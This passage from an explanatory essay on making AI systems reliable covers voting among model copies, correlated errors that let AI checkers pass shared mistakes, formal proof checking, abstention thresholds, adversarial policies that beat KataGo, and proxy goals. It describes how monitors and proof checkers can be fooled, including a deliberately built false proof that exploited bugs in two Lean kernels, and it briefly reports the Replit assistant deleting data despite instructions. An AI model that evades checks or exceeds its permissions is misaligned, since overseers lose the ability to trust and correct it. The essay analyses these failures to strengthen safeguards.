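A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, a wrong move wins only about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. A lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times as long.

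MAKER also discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Meyerson and colleagues found that answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did remove some shared errors. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

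The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even in 2025, but the puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each move has one correct answer, and a few lines of text describe the whole position. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a winning strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle too, and say they wanted to test execution rather than insight. Nothing happened in the outside world while the copies voted, so a wrong vote did no harm. Much real work lacks these advantages. For example, if a manager asks five models for a business plan, they will probably write five different plans, with no majority to count.

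The model also had to choose the right move more often than any wrong one. If it had chosen a particular wrong move 60% of the time and the right one 40%, requiring a three-vote lead would have selected the wrong move 77% of the time, and requiring a longer lead would have selected it even more often. One such systematic error among the million moves would probably have ruined the run.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work this finely could reduce the danger from superintelligence, because each agent would see little of the task and have little chance to collude with others. However, somebody or something still has to divide up the task. If a harmful plan consists of a million steps that each look harmless, voters who see one step at a time will approve all of them.

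### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers tested whether independent work produces independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, separate programmers write programs to the same specification, and the output is chosen by a vote among the results. The method copies the use of spare parts in hardware. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that programmers' design mistakes, unlike wear in physical parts, may not be independent.

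Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of one program, written by programmers working separately at two universities, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The engineer Jack Ganssle recounts that each version ran a million tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable. Yet two or more of them failed on the same input substantially more often than independent programs would, probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

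It is also hard to show that any given set of programs is an exception. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has nevertheless revived because language models have made extra versions easier to write.

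Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to both people and models.

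When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

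Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that more capable models made more similar errors. They subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers. Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may account for part of the trend, because when a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and have it counted as a shared error.

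Later work suggests that adding models to a panel soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, then the panel is worth

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the models' answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings.

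Choosing models from different families, such as Claude and Llama, lowers the correlation but may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models check the same claims and each accepts 10% of the false ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families by one method and 0.26 across families, which would raise that rate to 4.2% and 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate helps more than mixing families, reducing the rate to 2.0% even at the higher correlation. In the experiments, pairs from different families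 jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims. Pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% by one method of reading the models' internal activity and 8.4% by another, so mixing families gave no consistent benefit.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 frontier models, found that all of them missed some of the same open-ended problems in mathematics and coding. Voting cannot select the right answer if no model gives it. Correlations between pairs of models understated the rate of these shared failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right, though with 67 models and only a few options, some of that could be luck.

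### How mistakes pass from model to model

In many systems with several agents, one model works from another's output, so a mistake can spread. Goel and colleagues measured a version of this in training. They had small models label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained larger models on those labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. They then looked at questions that the small model got wrong but that the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the larger model still answered 72% of these questions correctly, but failed on the other 28%.

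A model that checks another model's work can also let shared mistakes through. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had failed. If people used today's models to check a superintelligence, the checkers would miss the errors they shared with it and mark some of its correct work as wrong.

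Judges may also favour models that resemble them. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the right answers were known, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

Shared judgements can affect people too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Not all of those rejections were mistakes, since good judges would agree that some applicants suit the job less well than others. But if a model wrongly rejects someone, applying to another firm is less likely to help.

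### Checking instead of voting

A checker that tests work against fixed rules can avoid these shared mistakes. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, uses a small program called a kernel to check that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false proof. A person or machine that makes more errors will need more attempts to write a proof, but any proof that a sound checker accepts is correct.

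A good but imperfect checker does not have this advantage. Suppose a model's proofs are right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right proof along with one in 1,000 wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept one right proof and about 0.1 wrong ones on average, so roughly 9% of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. A less reliable model would need a more reliable checker to keep that share from rising.

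On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). No referee could read that much, but one independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

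Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could follow the argument. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still did not prove the central inequality. In the same way, people could rely on some of a superintelligence's results without understanding them.

Checking also stops mistakes from spreading between agents. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved by hand. In 11 days, the agents proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them, The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. According to Anthropic, a shared plan listed each theorem and stored its proof once the system had accepted it. An agent could therefore build on thousands of results by other agents without inheriting their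 errors. Without checks, even a 0.1% error rate per theorem would have left about 30 false results in the final proof.

OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 also show the difference. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

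### What people still have to trust

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That slip is easy to spot, but others may not be. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem in that code. OpenAI had never claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

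The Riemann proof was safer in this respect because other people had written the statement in advance, work that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had examined their statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

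Using a checker also requires trusting it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but a bug in Lean's kernel let it through, according to the official account that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A second checker, nanoda, did not have that bug, but it had another. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs at once (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026). An honest mistake would almost never trigger two unrelated bugs, but someone can deliberately search for a false proof that passes both checkers, so the usual calculation for independent errors no longer applies. A superintelligence might be very good at such a search. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen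 an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his close supervision. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler that turns it into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler, so the two versions are unlikely to share a compiler bug. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

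The proof that con-leche is sound still depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Few mathematicians worry that this theory is inconsistent. A wrong statement or a software bug is a more realistic worry, and independent checks can reduce both risks.

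### From proofs to actions

Formal verification uses the same kind of proof to show that a program meets a specification, a precise description of what the program must do. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes 12,504 specifications for testing whether AI systems can write programs that provably meet them. Con-leche is one such program in use.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method to AI systems that act in the world. The approach needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. If people let the system act only when it has such a proof, the AI that makes the plans does not have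 to be reliable.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant. The world model predicts how temperature and pressure respond to each valve, and the specification requires the pressure to stay below a limit. The AI proposes a sequence of valve settings, and the verifier proves that the pressure will stay within the limit. If the model leaves out a corroded pipe, the pipe may burst even though the proof is valid. If the specification mentions only pressure, a plan that releases poisonous gas at low pressure will still pass verification.

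Such mistakes set a floor on the risk, much as shared causes do in a vote. Suppose the proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is seriously wrong, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the proven limit. Proving a lower limit would barely change the total, and a second verifier that used the same world model would not help either.

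Designers can reduce this risk by building uncertainty into the model and leaving wide safety margins. They can also compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and shut the system down when the two diverge. These precautions work best against gaps in the model that the system runs into by chance. A powerful planner may run into such gaps more often, because it searches a huge number of plans for ones that score well and pass the verifier. Some of those plans will pass only because of something the model leaves out, much as Kumar's false proof passed only because of bugs in the checkers.

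The value of a safety proof depends on the task. For railway signals or a computer chip, engineers can write a fairly complete specification and test their model against long experience. For a request such as "end this epidemic without harming anyone", the specification would have to define harm, which nobody knows how to do precisely, and the model would have to predict how millions of people behave.

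## What a system gives up to be more reliable

A system that may act only with a proof of safety gives up every useful action that nobody can prove safe. Other ways of making a system more reliable also have drawbacks. The system may leave questions unanswered, become less accurate on ordinary inputs, take more time or money, or have less freedom to act. Some of these losses are unavoidable, while others come from the way developers build systems today.

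### Answering only when sure enough

How sure a system should be before it answers, rather than abstaining, depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above 0, and so better than abstaining, when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

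A penalty of 9 points for a mistake gives the 90% threshold that Kalai and colleagues used as an example. If the penalty is 99 points, the system needs to be more than 99% sure, and if it is 999,999 points, more than 99.9999% sure.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) calls this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and somewhere in between for abstaining. The two versions agree if the penalty for abstaining is 1 ÷ (1 + c). The system only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above the threshold, not the exact chance.

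The threshold falls if abstaining does harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave both the old and the new server unusable. If stopping loses a points, the agent should continue when p is above (c − a) ÷ (1 + c). With c = 99 and a = 49, stopping does about half as much harm as a mistake, so the agent should continue if it is more than 50% sure.

A risk-coverage curve shows what a system gains by abstaining. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that, for any given coverage, the best policy is to answer the questions with the lowest risk. Imagine 1,000 questions, of which the system has a 99.9% chance of being right on 600, a 95% chance on 300 and a 60% chance on 100:

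| Questions answered | Coverage | Risk | Score if c = 9 | Score if c = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 600 | 60% | 0.1% | 594 | 540 |
| Easiest 900 | 90% | 1.7% | 744 | −660 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 5.6% | 444 | −4,560 |

The same system should answer 900 questions when mistakes do fairly little harm, but only 600 when they do a lot. As long as it is uncertain about some questions, it has to choose between more answers and fewer errors. Better knowledge improves this tradeoff by moving questions into the 99.9% group.

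### Confidence that means something

To produce this table, the system must sort easy questions from hard ones, and it needs good calibration to know where to stop. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule for any number of possible answers, and the rule is optimal when the system knows the true probabilities. If it overestimates them, the rule can do a lot of damage. Suppose the system assigns 99.5% confidence to its answers on the middle 300 questions but is right on only 95% of them. With c = 99, applying the rule correctly means answering them all, and the system loses an average of 4 points on each.

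*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. One reason is that human raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings can reward confidence more than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better calibrated, but on open-ended tasks these models have not become better at telling their successes from their failures.

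Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" make the problem worse. On these tests c is 0, so guessing a birthday raises the expected score even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Letting the model search the web doesn't change this, since it still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues propose that AI tests deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams have, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the test should deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is Chow's rule solved for c. They point out that if the test instructions don't include the threshold, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right, because some users need a model that abstains more often than others do. If the instructions include it, one model can be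 the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, so developers don't have to choose one level of caution for all users.

### Ordinary inputs and hostile ones

Abstention is most useful when nobody is choosing a system's questions to make it fail. An adversary can look for inputs on which the system is confident and wrong, such as an image with tiny pixel changes that make a program misidentify the object in it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some simple settings a model can resist such changes only by becoming less accurate on ordinary inputs.

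*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version of their argument. A model must classify an item as +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, also +1 or −1, that is right 90% of the time. It also has many weak clues, say 10,000. Each is a random number that leans towards the right class by 0.1 on average but scatters around that average by about 1, so it is right only 54% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the scatter to 0.01 but keeps the lean at 0.1, so a model that does this is almost never wrong.

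An attacker can shift every weak clue by 0.2 towards the wrong class. Each shift is small compared with the normal scatter, but together they move the average to the wrong side, so the model is almost always wrong. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1. Robustness in this example therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by 10 percentage points.

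More training data would not help, because the example already assumes that the model knows exactly how reliable each clue is. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a survey, finds that training against hostile inputs may raise accuracy when the training set is small but is likely to lower it when the set is large. Perhaps the hostile inputs are useful extra data when a model has little else to learn from.

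The proof doesn't show that every real task forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a model could have both if it had a clue that was always right and hard to alter. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that the conflict arises because models use shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. A model that relied on the causes of the right answer would keep working when the surroundings changed. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it may still score lower on an ordinary test in which nearly every cow stands on grass. The proposal partly resolves the conflict by judging models on their accuracy in changed surroundings instead of on ordinary tests.

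### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Go is a good place to look for the gap between average and worst-case performance because the two don't fundamentally conflict in the game, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A perfect player would beat both ordinary and hostile opponents. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

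KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for its suggested moves in any position but had no access to the network's internal workings.

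The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing that KataGo had used. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues prevented this with a fixed rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

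The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and got a different adversary. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans.

The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert among the authors learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

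Abstention would not have prevented KataGo's losses. For most of each lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture, so it would have kept playing under Chow's rule with c = 99.

Searching for longer helped KataGo only a little. With a million search steps per move it still lost 82% of games, and with 10 million it lost 72%, although each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million steps require about 2,400 times as much computing as the 4,096-step setting and take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

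### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The third defence addressed a possible weakness in KataGo's neural network, which processed the board mostly by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that this made it misjudge groups that stretch across the board, so they trained a new program with a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant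 points directly.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo before the repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| Extra ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
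| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The table isn't a fair ranking of the defences, because each adversary had a different amount of training. For example, the May 2024 version of KataGo looks worse than the December version only because it faced a stronger adversary. But each defence failed far more often than a superhuman player should against such a weak opponent.

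All the adversaries in the table won with rings. Tseng and colleagues found another attack, which beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search steps. In these games, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Its play relied on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched further.

The arms race between attackers and defenders increased the computing needed for attacks. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Defenders needed 18 times as much computing to find attacks to train against as to learn to resist them.

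Tseng and colleagues conclude that it takes little to defend against a fixed attack, but that defending against an attacker who adapts is much harder. Software repair has a similar problem. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and defended software with undisclosed flaws. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. The rounds belonged to continuing contests, so they aren't 117 independent tests, but they show that a repair that stops one attack may prove little about whether it will stop others.

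### Has anyone repaired KataGo since?

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and improved both strength and robustness. Their network won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo versions, while a similar network of the older type won 53.6%. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attack, the adversary's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. This supports the view that Go programs don't have to sacrifice average skill for robustness. But the robustness test used known games, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well until they faced a new adversary.

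In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he added many more examples to its training. He still calls the underlying problem "unsolved". Rings vary in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with other groups, and there are too many combinations for anyone to supply examples of them all. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

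KataGo continued training against blind spots through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's website. It has since adopted transformers for its main networks too. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the transformers play significantly better and misread fewer complicated fights. AI Sensei gives no results against ring attacks, and the 2024 experiment suggests that changing the network type would not be enough to stop them.

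Some weak spots in Go are unavoidable, since the game has too many positions for any computer to play perfectly. But a superhuman program need not make mistakes that a beginner can avoid once someone explains them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these mistakes, because practising only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that those copies never use. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or letting the program update itself while it is under attack.

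KataGo only plays Go and couldn't learn from its losses during these experiments. A superintelligence might notice that something was wrong after its first ring of stones was captured. It would also face many more kinds of attack than a board game allows, and one loss could matter more. The experiments therefore don't predict how often a superintelligence would fail, but they show that a system can be far better than humans on average and still make elementary mistakes.

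An error rate depends on who chooses the inputs. Large rings of stones are rare in normal play, so KataGo's flaw in handling them hardly affected its results for years. The adversary produced one in nearly every game. If an agent errs in one situation in a million, and an attacker can create that situation at will, the agent's error rate during the attack is close to 100%.

### Paying for checks

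A safeguard that looks cheap for one action may be unaffordable for a billion. Recall the imaginary fleet of agents that takes a billion actions a day and commits 1,000 errors, one of which does €10 million of damage. A check that prevented 90% of the damage would save about €9 million a day, or 0.9 cents per action. In general, a check is worth its price on average if

cost of the check < error rate × share of errors caught × average harm per error

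If a human reviewer takes 30 seconds per action and costs €30 an hour, each review costs 25 cents. For a system that takes a billion actions a day, checking every action would cost €250 million a day and occupy more than a million people. Running every action three times and taking a vote would be cheaper, but it would at least triple the computing bill and would not reduce systematic errors.

Reviewing only the riskiest actions is more practical. If software could pick out the 1% of actions that contained 90% of the errors, about 10,400 people could review them for €2.5 million a day. If they caught 90% of the errors they saw, they would save about €8 million. But only about one in 11,000 of the actions they reviewed would contain any error, and a typical reviewer would see a grave error about once in 50 years. Expecting people to stay alert enough to catch 90% of the errors would be optimistic.

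As long as the fleet makes errors, it has to give up something for checking. How much depends on current methods, and above all on how well the software identifies risky actions. An average also understates the value of a check if a single error could bankrupt the owner or kill people.

### Narrowing what a system may do

Another way to reduce the number of checks is to block dangerous actions. An assistant that can read a database but not change it can't delete the data, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. The database itself has to enforce the restriction, since the Replit assistant deleted data despite instructions not to.

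The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early shows that such a limit can take away little playing strength. The restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one when neither used search, and 461 when both searched 2,048 steps per move. It was therefore only slightly weaker against normal opponents, and the passing trick never worked on it again. A comparable rule against rings would also forbid many good moves, because a ring is sometimes the right thing to build.

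Specialization narrows a system in another way. The KataGo project offers a network trained for a few extra months on 9 by 9 boards. It is one of the strongest available at that size but can no longer judge other board sizes accurately. That is a reasonable trade-off for someone who only plays on small boards. A superintelligence is useful largely because it can do many kinds of work, so limiting it to one task would remove much of the reason for building it.

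A reliable system has to give up some freedom whenever the same action can be helpful or disastrous. A database assistant that isn't allowed to delete anything can't remove a customer's records when the customer asks. Its owner could let it propose deletions for a person to approve, which brings back the work of human review, but only for a small share of its actions.

### When the steadier system is worth more

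Suppose a capable agent gets 95% of its tasks right and 5% wrong. A steadier one gets 80% right and 0.1% wrong, and hands the remaining 19.9% back to its user. If a right result is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and handing back a task costs nothing, their average values per task are

capable agent: 0.95 − 0.05c

steadier agent: 0.80 − 0.001c

The steadier agent does better when c, the loss from a mistake divided by the gain from a success, is above about 3. At c = 99, it gains an average of 0.70 per task, while the capable agent loses an average of 4. The capable agent is the better choice for brainstorming or first drafts, where a bad result wastes only a minute.

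If the capable agent could predict which of its results were likely to be wrong, it could hand those tasks back and would probably beat the steadier agent at any value of c. Much of the advantage of a less capable system therefore exists because more capable systems predict their own errors poorly, which better training may correct.

Users may also prefer a steadier system because they will use it in unfamiliar situations. The KataGo website offers one small network whose maker seems to have tuned it to beat superhuman opponents. According to the website, this network may play poor moves when it is behind or in an unfamiliar position, so it may not suit people reviewing their own games. Amateurs' games are full of positions that strong programs rarely reach.

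The comparison changes if only the more capable system can do the task, because a steadier system that always declines it scores 0. By Chow's rule, an agent with a 95% chance of success is still worth using if a failure does less than 19 times as much harm as a success does good. If a failure would do more harm than that, people should use the agent only where they can check the result before acting on it.

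## Whether a small flaw in a goal stays small

Checking a result before acting on it helps only if the checker knows what a good result looks like. A mistake in a system's goal is a systematic error that can affect everything the system does, and a check based on the same mistaken goal will miss it. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because nobody can write down everything people care about, so developers give a system a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. For example, the owners of a video site may want viewers to be content and well informed, but they can measure clicks much more easily. Aiming for clicks instead may do little harm while the system is weak, but researchers disagree about whether the harm stays small once the system is very good at getting them.

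### One missing value

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that leaving out a single value could make the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

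These thought experiments each remove some value completely, so they provide little evidence about a goal that includes boredom but gives it slightly too little weight.

Goodhart's law is a more general reason for concern. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a system compares many plans and picks the one with the highest proxy score, where each score is the plan's true value plus an error. A high score can come from a high true value or from a large error in the plan's favour, so the system selects for both.

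### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world in which the things people care about compete for limited resources. In their example, a website's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement. If the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and nothing can fall below zero, the numbers might change like this:

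| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, each gain in the proxy score does more harm than good.

The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Suppose instead that well-being can fall indefinitely, and that moving x units of resources from well-being to revenue produces revenue worth 10√x. The net gain is 10√x − x, which peaks at 25 when x is 25, returns to zero when x is 100, and is a loss of 9,000 when x is 10,000.

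Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when a machine optimizes a goal that omits something people value, true value can fall below any level under two conditions. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when returns diminish. Second, at least one of the omitted things must be able to get bad enough to bring true value that low. The proof covers every method of optimization, and omitting one value out of a thousand is enough.

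The theorem also assumes that the goal never changes, that the system fully maximizes its proxy score, and that the things the proxy omits compete with it for resources. The last assumption isn't always true. In the discussion of *On the fragility of values*, a reader points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it. A system might likewise produce some of what people value as a by-product.

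### How often the measure is badly wrong

Even a goal that leaves nothing out may measure some things inaccurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result of pursuing such a goal depends on how rare extreme errors are. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially with size, as on a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, as with losses on financial markets.

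Imagine plans whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the light-tailed case, the errors follow the same curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the error exceeds 10 points in one plan out of 100, 100 points in one out of 10,000, and 1,000 points in one out of a million. A system picks the plan with the highest score:

| Plans compared | Average true value of the winner, light-tailed errors | Average true value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
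|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 4.3 | 0.0001 |

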